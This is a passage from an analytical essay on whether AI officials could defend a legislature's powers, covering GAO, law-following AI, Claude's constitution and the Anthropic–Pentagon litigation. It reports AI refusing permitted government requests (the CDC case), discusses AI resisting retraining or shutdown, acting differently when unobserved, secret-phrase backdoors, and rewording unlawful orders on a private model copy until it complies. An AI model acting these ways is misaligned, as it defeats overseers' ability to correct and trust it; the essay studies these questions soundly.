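Fontana and Huq try to explain what else officials care about. They define institutional loyalty to cover both how officials act and how they judge what is right. Officials may be sincerely loyal and feel that the institution's interests are their own. They may also disagree with the institution but still treat its interests as theirs, either to advance their careers or because they think the role demands it. Fontana and Huq mostly treat these forms of loyalty together because they lead to similar behaviour.

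Their example from the courts is Chief Justice John Roberts, who reportedly changed his vote in 2012 to uphold President Obama's health care law. They think he plausibly wanted to protect the Supreme Court's reputation in an election year, though they admit it is hard to be sure. Their examples from the executive branch are lawyers. Attorney General John Ashcroft and his deputy James Comey resisted White House pressure to authorise a surveillance programme they thought unlawful. In 2011, senior lawyers at the Justice and Defense Departments objected to Obama's military intervention in Libya on legal grounds. Jack Goldsmith, who once led one of these legal offices, described a political appointee as a "temporary steward" who often wants to preserve the institution's values and reputation.

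For Congress, Fontana and Huq cite the Legislative Reorganization Act of 1946. It cut the number of committees from 48 to 19 in the House and from 33 to 15 in the Senate. It also gave each committee a defined area, which let members specialise in overseeing particular parts of the executive. Historians of the act concluded that Congress wanted to strengthen itself as an institution. Fontana and Huq call it telling that they had to go back some seventy years for a legislative example.

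Roberts and the lawyers were arguably loyal to their institutions when they claimed less power for them. A Comptroller General who avoids a risky lawsuit to preserve the power to sue could be loyal in the same sense. But institutional ambition, as defined earlier, requires officials to use their institution's powers as well as preserve them. By that standard, using the power to sue only once in about fifty years counts against GAO.

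Institutional loyalty can also do harm. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the Bush administration claimed broad constitutional authority over detention and surveillance, although a friendly Congress would probably have granted much of it by statute. Fontana and Huq attribute this partly to Vice President Cheney's commitment to a stronger presidency. They warn that the constitution may forbid what serves an institution, and they would strengthen institutional loyalty in Congress but weaken it in the courts.

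### Reputation is a stake too

Dodaro could not win another term, but he still had a reputation to protect. An auditor's reputation depends on other auditors, lawyers and members of both parties believing that the auditor's reports are honest, and ignoring an obvious violation would have damaged his. Reputation is a personal stake, as career and pay are, so his case does not show an official acting without one.

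Reputation may explain GAO's conduct as well as the mandate does. An auditor who wants to look impartial has good reason to report violations and to say when there are none, and also has reason to avoid a lawsuit that looks partisan and might fail.

Dodaro and Walker continued to defend GAO after they left it. 540 former employees also defended it, signing a letter that criticized how the White House and the Senate committee had handled Ueland's nomination. They warned that GAO's staff could keep producing rigorous work "while losing the credibility that makes it useful to Congress". Few of them can have expected a job or a promotion from signing. They may have cared about the institution itself, or about the worth of the profession in which they had spent their working lives, and most of them probably could not separate the two motives.

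The case therefore supports only the claim that officials can defend a branch's powers, at least by reporting encroachments, without a career reward for doing so. Nobody has shown that they would do it with no reputation to protect. This matters for AI officials because a legislature can give an AI a mandate much more easily than it can give it a reputation it would mind losing.

### Giving an AI official the same loyalties

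Fontana and Huq describe four ways to produce institutional loyalty in people: rules about who enters an institution, rules about how they leave it, a clear mandate, and professional networks. Each has a rough counterpart for an AI official.

Selecting an AI official means choosing a model, and a legislature could examine a model far more thoroughly than a nominee. Ueland answered questions at one hearing, which he shared with a dozen other nominees. A legislature could give a model thousands of invented spending disputes, changing only the president's party, and reject the model if its findings changed with the party.

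But human recruits also select themselves. Brown stayed at GAO for three decades when she could presumably have worked elsewhere, and Congress can learn something about her from that choice that it could not learn from a hearing. A model does not apply for the post or turn down other work to keep it. Its supplier may sell the same model to the ministries that the office audits, and the model may not behave in real disputes as it does in the invented ones used to test it. Testing is also of little use if nobody has to take account of the results. If a president and a Senate majority can bypass a commission when they choose a person, they could also do so when they choose a model.

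For an AI official, rules about leaving office would become rules about replacing the model. A statute could forbid changes to the model or its standing instructions for a fixed period, except on listed grounds. An AI official would also have no next job to think about, unlike a human auditor who hopes to work for a company they audit.

A 15-year term makes little sense for software, however, because a model from 2026 would be badly outdated by 2041, and the office would have to repair security flaws long before then. Each update would be like a small reappointment, so an executive that wanted a milder auditor could press for an upgrade, with a good technical reason, instead of dismissing the old one. To prevent that, the legislature would have to protect the procedure for approving updates, for example by requiring an outside body to repeat the entry tests each time and publish what changed.

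GAO has a clear mandate, which it described in a decision on money withheld from the federal agency for museums and libraries as supporting Congress, including in its power of the purse. Fontana and Huq suggest that designers can divide up institutions so that each has a purpose its staff can identify with. A developer could train a model directly on an office's purpose, using the office's statutes and past decisions. Such a model would most resemble an official who serves the institution because the role demands it, whatever they privately think.

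GAO has issued many reports but filed only one impoundment lawsuit, so a model trained on its record would probably learn to report and never to sue. To change that, someone would have to write a rule for when the model should recommend going to court. If the rule were precise, an administration could stop just short of what would trigger a lawsuit, while a vague rule would leave the model following GAO's record.

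Training could also make a model too loyal to Congress, so that it might treat every late payment as an encroachment. The decisions in which GAO cleared a president would therefore be as valuable in training as those in which it found a violation.

Professional networks are the hardest of the four to reproduce. They connect officials with people outside the chain of command who can warn them, back them up or think less of them. For an AI official, the nearest counterpart would be regular contact with other institutions, such as courts, foreign audit offices and the internal watchdogs of ministries. If the AI official had to send its findings to several of them, they would notice when the findings stopped, whether or not it cared what they thought.

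Contact would provide information without the pressure of a colleague's good or bad opinion. That information might not be independent, because two offices that use the same model may agree only because they share its errors. Contact also gives outsiders a way to influence the system, for example through misleading documents from the agency under audit.

For now, the people who work alongside an AI official can supply the network. GAO has about 3,000 employees, and those who leave still remember its work and have friends in the profession. If a legislature handed most of an audit office's work to AI systems, it would save a lot of money, but thirty years later there might be hardly any former auditors left to object when someone tried to change the office's purpose.

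## AI in the executive branch: obedience by default, refusal by design

GAO watches the executive branch from outside, but most encroachments on Congress's powers need help from people inside it. Someone at the budget office has to prepare the document that withholds the money, and someone at the department has to tell grant recipients they won't be paid. These people work for the president and have no special reason to care about Congress's powers. Some officials have refused orders anyway, as Ashcroft and Comey did over surveillance, and a president who expects refusals has to plan around them. Several legal scholars argue that this protection would largely disappear if the work passed to AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision.

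### Why AI agents would obey

In *Executive Branch AI and the Rule of Law* (Lawfare, May 2026), Cullen O'Keefe, Alan Rozenshtein and Christoph Winter explain why human subordinates sometimes resist a president. The law protects them from losing their jobs for refusing to break it, and prosecutors under a later president may charge them if they do. Their political, moral and social commitments can also lead them to resist an order that is lawful but repugnant. O'Keefe, Rozenshtein and Winter see no reason to expect any of this from AI systems by default. They expect developers to optimise the systems for obedience to their principals, and ultimately to the president, unless the law requires otherwise.

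The personal stake in this argument differs from Madison's. His senator gains or loses as the Senate's power does, while an official who refuses an order for fear of prison has a stake in staying within the law. That fear protects Congress only when encroaching on its powers also exposes the official to punishment. It still gives Congress a good deal of protection, because it restrains even people who have never thought about the separation of powers.

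*The Unitary Artificial Executive* (Rozenshtein, 2025) looks at the same change from the president's side. The title refers to the theory that the US Constitution gives the president complete control of the executive branch. Rozenshtein, a former Justice Department lawyer, thinks the real obstacle to such control has always been practical, because nearly three million employees can delay a directive, misread it, or never find out what the president wants. Harry Truman predicted that Dwight Eisenhower, used to the army, would give orders from the Oval Office and nothing would happen.

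Rozenshtein imagines a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and social media posts. Agencies would check every memo against it, so the president would in effect have an opinion on wetlands permits and organic food labels. He estimates that even a president who loves policy detail has time for perhaps thirty issues, whereas the model would give every official in the government instructions in real time, all at once.

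In *It's Time to Worry About DOGE's AI Plans*, Schneier and Sanders (2025) worry about how quickly a president could redirect a government run by AI. They describe the civil service as ballast, because its size and continuity slow down any such attempt. To change how tens of thousands of people act, a president has to persuade or replace them. If AI systems took their place, a later president could change the government's conduct "at the press of a button", for example by editing one prompt so that a welfare programme favours a different group.

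AI agents might also stop leaks. The Lawfare article points out that Congress and the public learned of the My Lai massacre and the abuses at Abu Ghraib because people inside the government spoke up. Developers will have to build government AI systems to keep secrets, so officials may give those systems their most controversial work. A legislature would then lose allies and also the information it needs to contest encroachments on its powers.

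Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, are more cautious about what AI agents will be like. They note that human bureaucrats bring motivations and loyalties to their work, and they find it unclear whether AI agents can reliably emulate these. But they think AI agents could carry the legislature's wishes to the agencies more faithfully than people do. A civil servant who slows down an unlawful order can slow down a statute just as easily, so Congress might gain from obedient staff.

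Whether Congress gained would depend on whom the agents obeyed. An agent that treats the appropriations act as its highest instruction would serve Congress well, while one that gives the budget director's latest message that status would help make the act ineffective. Bullock and colleagues expect controllable systems to concentrate decisions in very few hands unless designers deliberately spread control. In the executive branch, the president and the president's appointees would have that control because they write the prompts.

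### Personal stakes also buy obedience

Human officials have reasons both to obey and to resist, and these are often the same. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, argue that bureaucracy depends on its staff responding to reward and punishment. Superiors can hold officials to their duties because officials want promotions, need their salaries and fear prison. The sociologist Max Weber's ideal civil servant carries out an order as if it matched his own convictions. In return, the state offers a secure career and little blame for decisions made within the rules.

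A personal stake therefore benefits whoever controls it. An official who receives an unlawful order may face dismissal this week if she refuses and prosecution in four years if she complies. Prosecution is also less certain, since it depends on an election and the president can pardon federal crimes, so many people in her position would comply.

The US government has recently made it easier to dismiss officials. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo 2026) describes a February 2026 rule that creates a class of career posts whose holders can be removed at will. On 29 June, the Supreme Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor* in *Trump v. Slaughter*. That 1935 precedent had let Congress protect the leaders of expert agencies from removal by the president.

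AI can strengthen these pressures without replacing anyone. In *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, Nagawa (2026) argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot perfectly observe what they think or do. AI tools let leaders observe more by combining records that used to sit in separate systems, so they can find and punish the officials they consider disloyal. Rozenshtein gives an early American example. In 2025 the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used Meta's Llama 2 model to sort federal employees' replies to an email offering deferred resignation. He warns that the same method could be used to check every government email for loyalty or dissent.

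Officials sometimes resist surveillance. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) describes a Chinese system called Zero Trust, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to withdraw it in 2019 under pressure from the bureaucrats it monitored. However, those officials were protecting their own incomes, and they would probably not fight as hard to defend a legislature's powers.

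The fair comparison is between an AI agent and an official whom the government can watch and dismiss. Having no personal stake may even help the agent here. An agent firmly disposed to refuse unlawful orders has no salary or pension to lose, so superiors who wanted it to comply would have to alter, trick or replace it.

Human officials have one clear advantage over AI officials in that they differ from one another. Schmitz and Bryson draw on the political theorist Bernardo Zacka, who argues that civil servants' varied moral outlooks correct and complement each other, and they connect this variety with whistleblowing. Copies of one model with the same instructions lack that variety. A minister's staff also can't test an unlawful order on a human civil servant without the civil servant finding out, but they could test it on a private copy of the model, reword it until the copy complied, and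 only then send it to the other copies.

Gunitsky doubts that rulers can stop depending on people. A ruler who replaces officials with AI comes to rely on a few engineers, whose work he cannot evaluate and who can decide which warnings reach him. These engineers have personal stakes. They might obstruct a ruler, but they would do it for themselves or for a rival, so a legislature could not count on them.

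### Easier oversight with the same incentives

Caputo offers a more hopeful view, in which AI strengthens the bodies that oversee the executive. Congress and the courts struggle to understand technical decisions, so they often check only whether an agency followed the right procedure. AI could explain the technical material to them, identify the assumptions behind a decision and search huge records with little effort.

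Caputo would also regulate the agencies' own AI. Each system used in an official decision would have a dossier that records its purpose, tests and versions. If an agency changed a model enough to alter the rule it applies, the agency would have to go through a formal process, much as it does when it amends the rule itself. This would make such changes less easy than Schneier and Sanders fear. A department could still replace a system that flagged too many unlawful delays, but it could not do so quickly and without notice.

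Broughel (2026) answers in *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* that AI can raise an agency's capacity without changing its officials' incentives. An agency's published reasons may not be the ones it acted on, and AI can help it produce more convincing reasons for a decision it has already made. In a reply printed with the essay, Caputo accepts that greater capability may not bring accountability and that legal reforms are probably necessary. He still thinks Congress, the courts and the public could create better incentives by using AI to oversee agencies directly.

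Recent events in Congress support Broughel. In September 2026 the majority did not act on the pocket rescission, even though GAO had explained why it was illegal. Caputo's tools would probably help more in court, where plaintiffs already want to win and have to prove what an agency did.

### A duty to follow the law

If AI agents lack the motives that make some people refuse, designers could build the refusal in. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) proposes that agents in government and other high-stakes settings should be loyal to their principals only within the law. It contrasts these with "AI henchmen", which would break the law whenever that served their principals' goals. An effective henchman would still avoid many crimes, because a scandal or lawsuit would hurt its principal, but it would commit those that nobody was likely to detect.

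O'Keefe and colleagues borrow the contrast from legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described a "bad man" who cares about the law only for the penalties it may bring. H. L. A. Hart described people who take an "internal point of view", accepting the law as a standard for their own conduct. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether an AI system could accept the law in this way. For their purposes, it is enough if designers can make it act as such a person would.

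O'Keefe and colleagues give an example that shows why they do not rely on punishment after the event. A prison warden forges a doctor's note so that the pharmacy stops a prisoner's medicine, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue a human warden for violating a constitutional right, and the state will probably pay the damages. An AI warden that did the same would not count as a "person" whom the prisoner could sue. The staff would not be liable because the AI had deceived them, and in a state with strong immunity the prisoner could not sue the government either. To fill this gap, O'Keefe and colleagues would make AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have rights.

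The duty would not cover every law. The proposal treats the central parts of constitutional and criminal law, and basic tort law (civil wrongs such as negligence), as much more important than specialised rules. It also leaves room for an agent to take some legal risk, since an agent that refused whenever a lawyer could raise a doubt would be useless.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that current models already read and reason about ordinary legal language with some reliability, so programmers would not have to translate laws into computer code, as earlier scholars often assumed they would. An agent could look up the relevant statutes and cases, follow changes in them, and consult human lawyers on hard questions.

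O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *AI Agents Must Follow the Law*, suggest that Congress attach a condition to agencies' AI funding. Before deploying an agent, the government would have to prove, by a method Congress had specified, that the agent follows the law. The test would need to check whether the agent behaves the same way when it appears to be unobserved, and whether a secret phrase can make it stop following the law.

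A duty of this kind is a standing mandate only if the president cannot easily remove it. DiNapoli (2026), in *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model*, observes that most current restrictions on the government's use of AI come from executive orders and agency directives, which the president is not legally bound to obey. A statute would be harder to remove, but a president can veto the bill. Congress would also have to keep insisting on the tests, and its record on the spending power is not encouraging.

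The pocket rescission shows how hard the legal judgement could be. A law-following agent at the budget office, ordered to hold back the $810 million, would have found GAO and the White House in open disagreement and no final ruling from the Supreme Court. If the agent deferred to the executive's own lawyers, it would refuse very little that a president seriously wanted. Relying on its own reading would in effect mean overruling those lawyers before any court had ruled. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan leave open the related question of whether a law-following requirement would intrude on the president's authority to interpret the law for the executive branch, though they think there are good arguments that it would not.

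Laws written for people may also fail to cover what an AI system can do. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) raises the problem of actions that are harmless when a person takes them but harmful at an AI system's speed or scale. Officials routinely ask individual grant recipients for more paperwork, but a system that sent the same request to every recipient of a programme in the last week of the fiscal year could stop the programme, even if each request was lawful.

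Governments could avoid some of these problems by keeping AI out of such posts. Schmitz and Bryson would treat it as a tool and keep clear lines of human accountability, with staff who can verify that the system works. That would preserve officials who can refuse, but perhaps only a few, since one person may end up signing off on work that once needed hundreds of people. O'Keefe and colleagues take no firm position on a ban but doubt that it would be wise, partly because governments may need trusted AI systems to supervise untrusted ones, and partly because foreign rivals might not limit their own use of AI.

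### Claude's constitution

A developer can train a model to follow a similar duty before any legislature requires it. In January 2026 the AI company Anthropic published a constitution for its Claude models, a document used in training that explains how Claude should behave and why. The constitution covers only Anthropic's general-access models, so a specialised model built for a government might follow different rules.

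Anthropic's reasoning about political power is close to that of the legal scholars. In the past, people who seized power illegitimately needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and ordinary employees, and could be stopped if enough of them refused. AI could make those people unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to refuse to help anyone concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The prohibition has no exceptions in the most extreme cases, such as an attempt to seize absolute control of a society.

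In less extreme cases, Anthropic asks Claude to consider whether people are gaining power fairly, such as by winning an election, or through fraud, coercion or evasion of constitutional limits. Claude should also weigh whether courts, elections and the press can still check that power, and whether those involved are acting openly. Anthropic also says Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on what current law requires. This standard is broader than a duty to follow the law and might cover the flood of paperwork requests.

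The pocket rescission is also a less clear-cut case. An elected president announced it publicly, and opponents could and did go to court. A model applying Anthropic's questions might reasonably treat it as an ordinary political dispute and help with the documents. Most of the encroachments described so far likewise take away a prerogative gradually, under a legal theory that somebody is willing to defend, and few look like a coup.

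The constitution also limits how Claude may resist. When Claude's aims conflict, Anthropic wants it to generally prioritize safety above the others, meaning that it should not undermine appropriate human oversight of AI during the current period of development. Claude may disagree with the people it works for, raise concerns and decline to take part, as a conscientious objector would, but it may not deceive them, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist being shut down or retrained.

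These limits apply even if Anthropic's official processes engage in extreme misconduct. Claude should then stop helping and become passive, but still not resist retraining. Anthropic also wants Claude, for now, to rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, though it accepts that an exemplary human professional might sometimes make such a report.

### Where refusal stops

Both proposals would give an AI official a reason to refuse that does not depend on a career or a fear of prison, provided that training actually instils it, which experiments would need to test. This would be an improvement over an agent that simply obeys. But refusal can stop only an encroachment that needs the agent's help, and some require only inaction. If the agent at the budget office declines to process an order to withhold money, the money is still withheld. To defeat the order, the agent would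 have to release the funds against its principal's instructions or alert somebody who could force their release.

Neither proposal helps much with that second task. A law-following agent must not break the law in its own actions, and O'Keefe and colleagues argue for such agents based on what the agents would refuse to do for their principals. Anthropic likewise presents its absolute prohibitions as limits on Claude's own actions, and does not direct Claude to prevent others from doing what the prohibitions forbid.

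Anthropic's rule that Claude must not resist correction creates a further difficulty. Suppose Claude ran a ministry's payments system and refused to divert money that parliament had reserved for the courts. If the ministry changed its instructions, Claude could refuse again. The ministry could then switch to another supplier's model or press Anthropic to retrain Claude, and Claude should not sabotage the replacement or resist the retraining. Its refusal would last only until somebody with the authority to correct it used that authority. A system bound by this rule cannot guard its office against the people who may correct it, whereas Madison's senator can guard hers against a president, who has no way to retrain her.

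Anthropic accepts this drawback, mainly because nobody can yet verify an AI system's values and judgement well enough to trust it to resist. Training is imperfect, and a model with mistaken values could resist correction as firmly, and argue as persuasively, as a model with good ones. If both accept correction, people can fix the one with mistaken values. Anthropic concedes that Claude will then also hold back when resistance would have been right, and hopes such cases are rare.

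Anthropic is cautious about outside reporting by Claude because it does not think Claude's judgement is good enough yet, and because society has no established way to receive and check such reports. Claude often sees only part of a situation, and somebody might deceive it to provoke a harmful intervention. A forged memo that convinced one copy of a model could convince every other copy that read it.

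O'Keefe and colleagues base their limit on a concern for legitimacy. They would rather constrain AI agents by law than by values a company chooses, because elected bodies make the law and courts interpret it. The same reasoning counts against an agent that appoints itself to enforce the law on others, since no elected body has given it that job.

These reasons are strong against an AI official that fights to keep its own post or programming. Madison could tolerate ambitious officials because voters and rival branches could still restrain them, but an official that nobody can correct escapes that restraint. These reasons are weaker against an official that reports encroachments because the law requires it to. The Lawfare article asks whether designers could make executive AI systems alert Congress automatically in appropriate cases, send live updates to its committees, or comply with subpoenas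 and court orders without waiting for permission. Such a system would not need to decide for itself when to rebel, and its reports would not be the unauthorised kind that Anthropic rules out, because its assigned role would require them.

Congress would have to prevent the department that runs the system from removing this duty through an update. Even then, the supplier could change the model. Whether the supplier gave in to a government's demands would depend on people with money and reputations to lose, as it did in Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department.

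## Anthropic and the US Defense Department: resistance that came from the supplier

Anthropic's dispute with the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began as a disagreement over contract terms. US intelligence and defence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the department signed a two-year agreement with Anthropic worth up to $200 million. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), written by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes what happened next in detail, and most of its account is undisputed.

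### Two uses that Anthropic would not permit

Anthropic's contract with the department ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon can kill without a person deciding on each attack. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude and had no technical means of enforcing these limits.

In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that lawmakers had not foreseen, which implies that a use could be lawful and still dangerous.

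Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable but said other suppliers had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, the department would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created to keep saboteurs out of military computer systems. Hegseth said he might instead use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei replied publicly that the company "cannot in good conscience" agree.

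On the afternoon of the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with a six-month phase-out for agencies such as the Defense Department. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The government's lawyers later conceded that no statute allowed that ban. Hegseth made the designation formal on 3 March. The next day Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating with Anthropic, emailed Amodei that he thought the two sides were "very close here".

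### The lawsuits

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In California, Judge Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March, which temporarily stopped the government from carrying out Trump's and Hegseth's orders and the designation under a 2010 law. The department could still change suppliers by ordinary lawful means.

The federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, refused on 8 April to suspend the designation made under a 2018 law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave more weight to the military's freedom to choose its AI during an active conflict than to one company's financial losses.

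On 27 August Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. She found that the government had punished the company for criticising it in public, had given it no chance to respond beforehand, and had misused the 2010 law. A month later, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). That ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar it from defence work (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, Associated Press). Lin's ruling also remained in effect.

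By then the department had nearly finished replacing Claude. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) described a fast-tracked move to other companies' models. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request (Vincent, 2026, *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight*). The court had not answered by 20 November, when Morse predicted that it would probably agree (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

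### The department's case

Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to seize a veto over military operations. He said the president and the American people should decide such matters, not "unelected tech executives". The argument is serious because voters cannot replace Amodei as they can a president. A company that refuses a lawful use on moral grounds is making a public decision without being accountable to voters, and the next supplier may have different morals. Anthropic had also agreed in 2025 to offer Claude to all three branches of government, so a supplier's terms could restrict Congress as easily as the military.

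The department had a practical worry too. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders told him in December 2025 that the department would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. Thayer (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the armed forces face too much uncertainty when a supplier they depend on reserves control over lawful uses. Thayer also filed a brief for the department.

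In court, the government argued mostly that Anthropic could not be trusted. It conceded that the company could not access models already running on military systems, but feared that it might secretly train its own policy views into the next version. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, found that fear reasonable. It is at least not absurd, because a buyer cannot fully check a model's dispositions, and Anthropic openly trains its general-access models to refuse some requests on political principle.

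Lin found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage a model. She noted that the department tests each new model before using it, and that Hegseth had considered compelling Anthropic to supply the product he then called a risk. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented in Washington, wrote that the 2018 law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

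The Pentagon has said it does not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*. If so, the two sides were mainly fighting over who decides how Claude is used. The department had a good argument on that question, but it could have acted on it by buying from another supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

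### Who had something to lose

Anthropic expected the full set of measures to cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue. More than a hundred business customers contacted the company with doubts about working with it, and one partner moved its work for the Food and Drug Administration to a rival model. Anthropic also said the government had attacked its reputation. Staff at its competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic.

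Anthropic's reasons for refusing in February differed from its reasons for going to court in March. In February it had a financial reason to give in, because Hegseth had spelled out the consequences of refusing. Anthropic said that giving up the limits would erode the purpose for which it was founded. Michael accused it of using the negotiations for public relations, and a reputation for caution may well help it recruit staff and win customers. Both accounts could be true. After the designation, however, Anthropic had an obvious financial reason to sue. Its losses also helped give it standing to sue, whereas the Comptroller General lost his suit against Vice President Cheney partly because he had suffered no injury of his own.

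Officials had stakes as well. Hegseth had publicly called his decision final, so backing down would have embarrassed him. Michael wrote the risk assessment on Anthropic while he was negotiating with the company, although the department's rules gave that task to the under secretary for intelligence. Eight other agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, ordered their staff to stop using Anthropic's products, most of them within hours of Trump's post. Lin later ruled those orders unlawful. The agencies' compliance shows that human staff do not always slow a president down, though a technology manager told to change suppliers would be unlikely to suspect a constitutional violation.

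Nothing in the court's account suggests that Claude had anything to lose or took part in the resistance. Copies already installed could keep working for the department while Anthropic was suing it. The government's lawyers did mention one case of refusal, in 2025, when the commercial version of Claude turned down some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the national public health agency. Anthropic treated this as a problem and worked with the government to fix it.

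### A company's interests and a branch's powers

Madison wanted to connect an official's interests with the constitutional rights of the office. Anthropic had a motive and the means to resist the executive, but its interests were those of a company. The two limits it defended were meant to protect people from surveillance and unreliable weapons, and did not protect any prerogative of Congress or the courts.

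Anthropic argued that Trump's order violated the separation of powers because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised it. Lin rejected that claim, finding that the company had made only passing references to procurement laws and Congress's power of the purse. Anthropic won instead on its own rights to free speech and a hearing, and on limits in federal statutes. The grantees who sued over pocket rescissions were also protecting their own interests.

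Through its lawsuit, Anthropic, a private company, still enforced a duty that the executive owed to Congress, because doing so helped its own case. The 2010 law requires the defence secretary to tell congressional committees which milder measures the department considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical notices that left this out. Congress did not ask for the missing explanation, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, but Lin counted the omission against the department anyway. The court's account covers only this formal procedure, and members of Congress may have objected in other ways.

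Anthropic brought the dispute to court, so the judges did not need ambition of their own to take it up. They could restrain the government's punishment of the company, but no ruling required the department to accept Anthropic's limits. Even Lin, who ruled against the department on nearly everything, left it free to choose a supplier that would allow all lawful uses.

Resistance by a supplier has serious limits. If the department can buy an equally good model elsewhere, one company's refusal does not prevent the use it objects to. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's break with the department. If no other supplier will do, a refusal can prevent that use, but then Hegseth's complaint about a private veto is largely correct, which makes the resistance harder to justify in a democracy the more effective it is.

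A company can also change its mind. One that wants government contracts always has some reason to compromise, and Congress has no say in when it does. In April 2026, while both lawsuits were under way, Amodei and senior White House officials discussed working together on Mythos, a new Anthropic model used in cybersecurity. Such talks are ordinary, and nothing suggests Anthropic offered to give up its limits in return.

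### Giving Congress the decision

*Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* (O'Keefe, 2026) proposes that Congress approve the executive's riskiest uses of AI before they begin, much as the Senate confirms senior officials. If a few AI systems could do nearly all of a department's work, their design would matter at least as much as who leads it.

Congress would first pass a law listing "Protected Use Cases", in which the executive could not use AI without specific permission. O'Keefe suggests listing criminal investigations, prosecutions, domestic intelligence and domestic military deployments. Narrow AI systems would be exempt, and agencies could develop and test other systems without permission. To put one into use, the president would send Congress a detailed proposal covering the model, its safeguards, its test results, who may operate it and for what purposes, and which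 later changes are allowed. Congress could amend the proposal and would then vote on it as an ordinary bill.

O'Keefe helped develop the idea of law-following AI, but he thinks it is not enough because clever systems will find gaps in the law. Although Congress cannot write a rule for every gap in advance, it could examine a particular system and reject it for poor judgement or "character", much as senators can reject a nominee for reasons not listed in any statute.

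Under this scheme, the surveillance half of the Anthropic dispute would probably have gone to Congress. Anthropic could still have declined to sell, but elected legislators would have decided whether the government could use AI that way at all. That would answer much of Hegseth's objection to executives making public decisions. O'Keefe's examples do not include autonomous weapons used abroad, though he does not offer a complete list.

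O'Keefe takes seriously the objection that Congress is too gridlocked and too inexpert for the job, and that its delays could leave the government less capable. He answers that many agencies would be exempt, and that early Congresses controlled military spending down to the soldiers' daily rations. To provide expertise, he proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for the majority and the minority. He admits that these resources are unlikely to wake Congress from its "current slumber".

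Under O'Keefe's default ban, the president would get nothing until Congress acted, so members could protect their power without starting a fight. In a pocket rescission, by contrast, the president wins if Congress does nothing. Party loyalty could still defeat this protection, because a majority that liked the president's programme could approve it with little scrutiny. A later Congress that regretted the approval could reverse it only with the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto, unless the original law had an expiry date.

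Frequent model changes would be another difficulty. Anthropic told the court that it cannot update a Claude model like ordinary software and must train a new one to replace it. If Congress had to vote on every replacement, the government would often be using outdated AI. If Congress approved replacements in advance, the system in use could soon differ from the one legislators had examined.

O'Keefe would also impose civil and criminal penalties on officials who wilfully used AI without approval, and on suppliers who wilfully helped them. The penalties for suppliers would provide part of what was missing in the Anthropic case, because a company asked to provide a domestic surveillance system would have a financial and legal reason to check that Congress had approved it, whatever the company thought of surveillance. This would tie the company's interest to a power of Congress, as Madison wanted.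 But the Justice Department, which answers to the president, would bring any criminal charges, so a supplier might worry about prosecution only if it expected the president's party to lose the next election.

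## Experiments on whether AI systems acquire interests of their own

Anthropic had billions of dollars to lose in its dispute with the Defense Department, while Claude, as far as anyone could tell, had nothing to lose. Diella's avatar told Albania's parliament that it had no interests at all. Experiments can test whether a given model has interests of its own. Developers train models on an enormous amount of human writing and then reward some of their behaviour, and either step could give a model aims that nobody intended.

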